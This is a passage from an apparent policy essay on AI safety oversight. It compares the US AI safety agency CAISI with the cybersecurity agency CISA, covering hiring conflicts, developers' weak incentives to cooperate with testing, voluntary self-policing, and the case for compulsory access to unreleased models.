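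Close ties to one company are also risky. Burns's background at Anthropic made him well qualified to test advanced models, but it also made him unacceptable to the White House. Most engineers with that experience come from a few developers, so CAISI has to hire from those companies. It could recruit from several of them and keep staff out of decisions about their former employers.

### Two ways AI is different

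CISA helps victims of hacking, so a water company has an interest in following its advice, even if it doesn't always do so. An AI developer, by contrast, creates the hazard that a safety agency looks for, and a test that finds one may delay a valuable product. Developers will therefore be least willing to cooperate when the results are worst. In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check their work, ABC News reported. CISA's Secure by Design pledge was weak for the same reason, since it also relied on companies to police themselves.

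Developers also know far more about their models than any government does. CISA can scan a utility's internet-facing equipment without asking. An AI safety agency can test a released model from outside, but it can't examine an unreleased one unless the developer agrees or the law requires access. The case for compulsory access is therefore stronger for AI than it was for CISA. Of the three governments, only the EU has given its AI agency a general power to demand it.
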